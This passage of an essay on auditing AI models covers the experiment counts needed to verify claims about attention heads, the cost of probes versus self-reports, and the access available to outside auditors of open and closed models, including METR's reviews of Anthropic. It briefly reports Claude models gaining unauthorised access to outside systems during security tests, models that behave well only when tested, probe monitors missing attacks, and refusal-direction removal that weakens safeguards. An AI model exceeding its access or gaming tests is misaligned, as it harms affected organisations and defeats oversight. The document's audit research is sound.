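D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) × KL(P(a) ‖ P′(a))

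P(a) gives the probabilities of the results of experiment a on the real network, and P′(a) gives them for a network θ′ that would make the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how well one result distinguishes the two networks on average. The experimenter chooses w, the share of trials for each kind of experiment, to make the hardest θ′ to distinguish from the real network as easy to distinguish as possible.

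One of their tests gave Qwen2.5-7B unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the right answer was the recipient's name. The researchers tested the claim that a set of at most seven of the model's 784 attention heads carries the answer by replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence with a different right answer. For the claim to hold, the model had to switch to that answer more than 90% of the time.

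In a separate check, the chosen heads succeeded 93.8% of the time. For a simple success-or-failure experiment like this one, we can calculate D* directly:

D* = 0.938 × log(0.938 / 0.9) + 0.062 × log(0.062 / 0.1) ≈ 0.0092

Dividing 3 by 0.0092 gives a minimum of about 330 experiments. The researchers had predicted 550, and the test took 777.

The number of experiments needed rises steeply as the success rate approaches the threshold. In a smaller model, SmolLM2 360M, the heads that carried the answers to questions about capital cities succeeded 90.7% of the time. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 11,000 experiments for that rate. The predicted number was 15,414, and the test took 14,093.

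He and colleagues tested 223 claims about attention heads in seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and established 220 of them. Each took between 32 and 45,000 live experiments. For 89% of them, the number fell within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand. An auditor can therefore use a small pilot study to estimate how many experiments the full test of a claim will need.

Finding the right heads took much more work than confirming them. The searches and pilot studies used 8 million experiments on saved activations, and the 220 successful tests used about 340,000 live experiments. Estimating a success rate from a small sample takes fewer experiments but is unreliable. In tests on six GPT-2 models, using 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were off by half a percentage point.

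Some claims take many experiments to establish even though they are true by a wide margin. He and colleagues studied integrated information, a measure of how much a network's parts work as a whole, which one theory identifies with consciousness. In some small networks, its value jumps when the network changes slightly. Near one such jump, integrated information exceeds 0.5 bits by 0.39 bits, but D* is only 0.594h², where h is the distance to the jump. At h = 0.01, establishing that the value exceeds 0.5 bits takes at least about 50,000 experiments, and halving h quadruples that minimum.

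In other cases D* is zero, and no number of experiments is enough. The paper gives an example of two small networks, one in which each of four units reads the other three, and one in which signals pass along a chain. Anyone who sets the input and reads the output two steps later finds identical probabilities in both, although the integrated information is 0.28 bits in the first and zero in the second. Recording just one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

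If two models gave the same answers to every question an auditor could ask, the auditor could not tell them apart by questioning them, however little effort each question took. Access to the weights removes this obstacle, but auditors still need to run experiments because nobody can test every possible prompt.

### When a tool pays for itself

A live probe is cheaper per question than a report, but a report needs no new tool for each new question. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the auditor asks the same thing. Let F be the fixed cost of building and testing a tool, c(T) its cost per question, and c(R) the cost of a report. The tool becomes cheaper after this many questions:

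N = F / (c(R) − c(T))

If a tool uses at least as much computation per question as a self-report, it never recovers the computation spent building it. This is often true of explainers, so they need to be more accurate or reveal more than self-report to be worth building.

Most of the one-time effort of building a probe goes into its data. Guan and colleagues trained each probe on 20,000 labelled answers and used another 10,000 to adjust and test it. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label the attacks and the harmless requests that most resembled them.

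A probe may also need training on the kind of conversations it will monitor. One of the Gemini probes, trained only on short texts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training a similar probe on long texts reduced the miss rate to about 1%, but cost 22 times as much. A better-designed probe trained only on short texts missed 3%.

Further probes on the same texts require less computation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that most of its computation went into generating the target's answers. The researchers generated these once for each model and dataset, then reused the saved activations for many probes. The auditor still needs new labels for a new question.

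The labels for the professor's hint come from rerunning the model with and without it. For the 70-billion-weight model, 30 answers with the hint and 30 without take about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, as many as 220 self-reports that don't start from scratch. Labelling 1,000 conversations takes 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, and fitting the probe adds very little. The probe would take less total compute than self-report after about 220,000 questions, or about 10,500 if each report has to start from scratch.

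This treats self-reports as free to trust. An auditor also has to check how often they are right, and this validation has a fixed cost, V. The formula becomes:

N = (F − V) / (c(R) − c(T))

If V is as large as F, a tool that costs less per question is cheaper from the first question.

An auditor can estimate V from the limit derived by He and colleagues. Suppose the auditor wants to establish that reports about the hint are right more than 90% of the time. If the reports' true accuracy is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and the auditor needs at least 180 checks. If it is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. A probe needs the same kind of checks, and the auditor can use the same rerun conversations for both.

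If 200 of the 1,000 labelled conversations are for testing, then testing the reports also requires those 200. The probe's extra cost is then only the 800 training examples, and it becomes cheaper than the reports after about 176,000 questions instead of 220,000.

Too few checks can make a method unusable. An auditor who finds no errors still needs 59 independent checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. In one of its four settings, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases, and its procedure returned no alarm threshold.

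For a new kind of question, a probe needs new labels and new training, while the model can answer straight away. But the auditor can't assume that the new answers are as reliable as the old ones, and has to check them too. Hase and Potts' training, for example, helped far less with general edits than with hints.

Training a model to give better reports also adds a fixed cost to self-report. As Belinda Li points out, this training can change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. The labels may then be out of date, so the developer has to produce new ones during training or accept some errors. An outside probe doesn't change the model it examines, so its labels stay correct until the developer updates that model.

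Staff time can matter more than any of these costs. If a probe takes $3,000 worth of an engineer's time, the same money would buy more than 850,000 cached self-reports at the Opus prices. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* did not measure what it costs to have people review alarms, so it makes no claim about whether its monitors would be worth using overall.

A company that handles a million conversations a day would reach 176,000 questions in a little over four hours. An auditor with 500 suspicious transcripts would never reach that number and would do better to use the computation to rerun the most suspicious ones.

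## Open-weight and closed models

The resources a method requires matter only to people who can use it, and most people who talk to a language model can use very few of the methods described so far.

Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on another firm's model and adds hidden instructions to every conversation, including the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." A student gets the answer B and asks the model whether anyone's opinion influenced it. The student can't see that sentence, but the company can delete it and run the question again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's reports are right 70% of the time, the student's best guesses 60%, and the company's reruns 95%. The same model's reports are then 10 points more accurate than the student's guesses and 25 points less accurate than the company's reruns.

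*Can LLMs Introspect?* would not count the model's knowledge of the sentence as privileged access, because anyone who read the whole input could know the same thing, but the student has no better source than the model.

| Observer | Ask the model | Rerun edited prompts or train an imitator | Read or alter activations | Record of the original conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Yes | A few prompts, by hand | No | Own chats, without hidden instructions |
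| Customer with sampling access | Yes | Yes | No | Own conversations and instructions, but not the provider's |
| Outside auditor with negotiated access | Yes | Yes | If the agreement allows it | Whatever the developer hands over |
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything it kept |
| Anyone holding public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only conversations on their own machine |

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use every method in the table, but may know less about a particular conversation than the student who took part in it. According to the copy argument, a copy of the model always matches the original's self-report, but this requires the complete transcript as well as the weights. So a model that has read a hidden instruction can have an advantage even over someone who has its weights.

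### What publishing the weights adds

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code.

Publishing the weights lets researchers check each other's results. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, for example, could recheck Li Ji-An and colleagues' result on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't need permission from Meta, Llama's developer, and Meta couldn't redact their findings. A developer also can't quietly update a copy that someone else has downloaded.

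Most developers publish less than the standard definition of open source AI requires. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the required information about training data.

Having only a model's finished weights limits what an auditor can explain. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's stray Russian replies to faulty training examples because they could search the training data. Rubin and colleagues could track the gap between probe and self-report through a model's training because OLMo's developers had published copies from many stages. Without the training data, an auditor might discover that a model sometimes replies in Russian, but not which training examples caused this.

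The best open-weight models are also a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models.

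Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An outsider can therefore read activations only in models about three months behind the best that the public can use, and possibly further behind the best that exist.

Even downloadable models can be hard to study. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each, nearly 16 times as much as the 70-billion-weight model in the cost examples. Ergo uses only 55 billion weights per token, so it needs about a fifth less computation per token than the smaller model, but an auditor still has to store all 1.1 trillion. Most of the open-weight models in the experiments described so far have between 7 and 70 billion weights, so the results may not hold for models of Ergo's size.

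### Reconstructing a particular conversation

A company that hosts an open-weight model can round the published weights to save memory, train the model further, or add instructions that the user never sees. It also decides whether to keep logs.

An auditor with the public weights and the visible part of a conversation can test guesses about the hidden part. The auditor adds a suspected instruction, c, to the visible prompt, x, and calculates how much more probable it makes the recorded reply, y:

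evidence for c = log P(y | c, x) − log P(y | x)

Small differences in token probability compound over a long reply. If the instruction makes each of 300 tokens 5% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 2.3 million times more probable (1.05³⁰⁰).

But a good fit does not prove that the guessed instruction produced the reply. Several plausible instructions might fit about equally well, and an instruction to write that exact reply would fit best of all. A bad fit is also ambiguous, because the reply could have come from an instruction nobody has guessed or from a retrained copy of the model.

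Self-report could supply the guess. If the student can still continue the conversation, the model may quote the hidden instruction when asked, unless the host has told it not to. The auditor can then check the quotation with the calculation above.

Cryptography can establish which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently can't check this. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text on its way to the user. The paper's prototype, FlashProve, uses zkSNARKs, short proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly. These proofs can keep some of the inputs secret, so the provider can commit to a model in advance and later prove that a given reply came from it without revealing the weights.

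Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times the resources of running the model normally (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so a host would probably prove only disputed replies. A proof also doesn't explain why the model answered as it did, and the host might still keep its instructions to the model secret.

Even a developer with complete logs can miss an important incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January,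 was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and the company came across in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Someone with Claude's weights but none of these logs could not have found the incidents. Asking Claude would not have helped either, because it has no memory of past conversations.

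### Closed models and the developer's word

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have to rely on the model's self-reports, its behavior in their tests, and what the developer tells them.

A customer without the weights can still learn a lot by testing a model's behaviour. They can delete the professor's hint and rerun the question, fit a regression to the model's choices, or train another model to imitate it. But these methods cover only the situations the customer tries. Barez and colleagues argue that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is not robust against a model that behaves well only to pass the test.

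If a customer of a closed model wonders whether it suspected a test, they can't suppress that suspicion in the activations and see what changes. They can ask the model, but they have little means of checking its answers to questions like this, which are the ones where outsiders most need self-reports.

Developers' statements can also be hard to check. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close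 the estimate was to 2.

The difference affected METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

An outside auditor can negotiate for more access than a customer has. The terms can vary considerably, as they did in METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

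*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers, all from METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

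The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR published the review on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the company's feedback and kept their conclusions.

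METR had much more access when it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

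METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for that estimate. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

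The evaluators' access had limits too. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a researcher who has downloaded a model doesn't face.

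The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published in full, while the study with far deeper access lost most of its best evidence to redaction. This makes sense, since an evaluator who sees more will also see more that the developer wants to keep secret. But the amount of redaction also depends on the subject. METR ran an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

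Outside access can also change what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR later updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

None of this tested what a model can report about itself. The October reviewers read a document, and the November study was about the speed of research, which can be studied without replaying conversations or probing activations.

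Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR might allow such tests. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

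### Who can demand access, and why developers refuse

METR had to negotiate for access, but the European Commission can legally demand it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, either to check a provider's compliance when documents alone are not enough or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through the interface that paying customers use or by other suitable technical means, including access to source code. Providers that refuse risk a fine.

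The article doesn't name weights or activations. "Other suitable means" could include them, depending on how the Commission interprets the phrase, and a probe or a replay would be impossible without them. Only the Commission holds this power, so it gives customers and university researchers no right of access.

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by giving an auditor a document or by letting the auditor run experiments on the model's activations, but only the experiments would show whether the model's self-reports were accurate.

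Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anthropic writes that some of the information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The weights are more sensitive still, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy, and a thief could run it without the developer's monitoring or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

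Some auditing methods can also be misused. Macar and colleagues got Gemma to report far more injections by removing the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. The same change would make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, so a developer that lets outsiders alter activations freely gives them something close to an unprotected model.

These are good reasons not to hand over the weights, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse supervised use. An auditor can work at the developer's premises, on its equipment, as METR's team does. Or a developer could run an auditor's probe on its own servers and return only the scores, though the auditor would then have to trust that the developer had run the probe on the model its customers use.

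Proofs like FlashProve's could reduce the need for that trust. If the developer had committed to its weights in advance, an auditor who inspected them on site could confirm that they produced a disputed reply. In principle, a proof could also cover a probe's score, because applying a probe adds only a small calculation to the model's own. Someone would still need access to the activations to train the probe.

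Another drawback of supervised access is that other researchers can't easily repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

### Experiments that outsiders cannot repeat

The best-known evidence that models can detect changes to their own activations comes from Lindsey's injection experiments on Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Customers can ask Claude whether it notices an injected thought, but they can't inject one themselves.

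Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they couldn't replicate Lindsey's experiment directly because, being outside Anthropic, they had no access to the model. They tested open-weight models instead and found that these often mistake a manipulated prompt for an injection. This is a reason to doubt that Claude can tell the two apart, but Claude may work differently.

Outsiders also can't compare Claude's reports with a probe on the same activations, a comparison Ferrara made for Qwen and Mistral. He leaves open whether larger or closed models would report alterations better than the ones he tested. He has released his test as a software library that works with existing benchmarks. Anthropic could run it on Claude, and so could METR's team if its access lets it alter activations.
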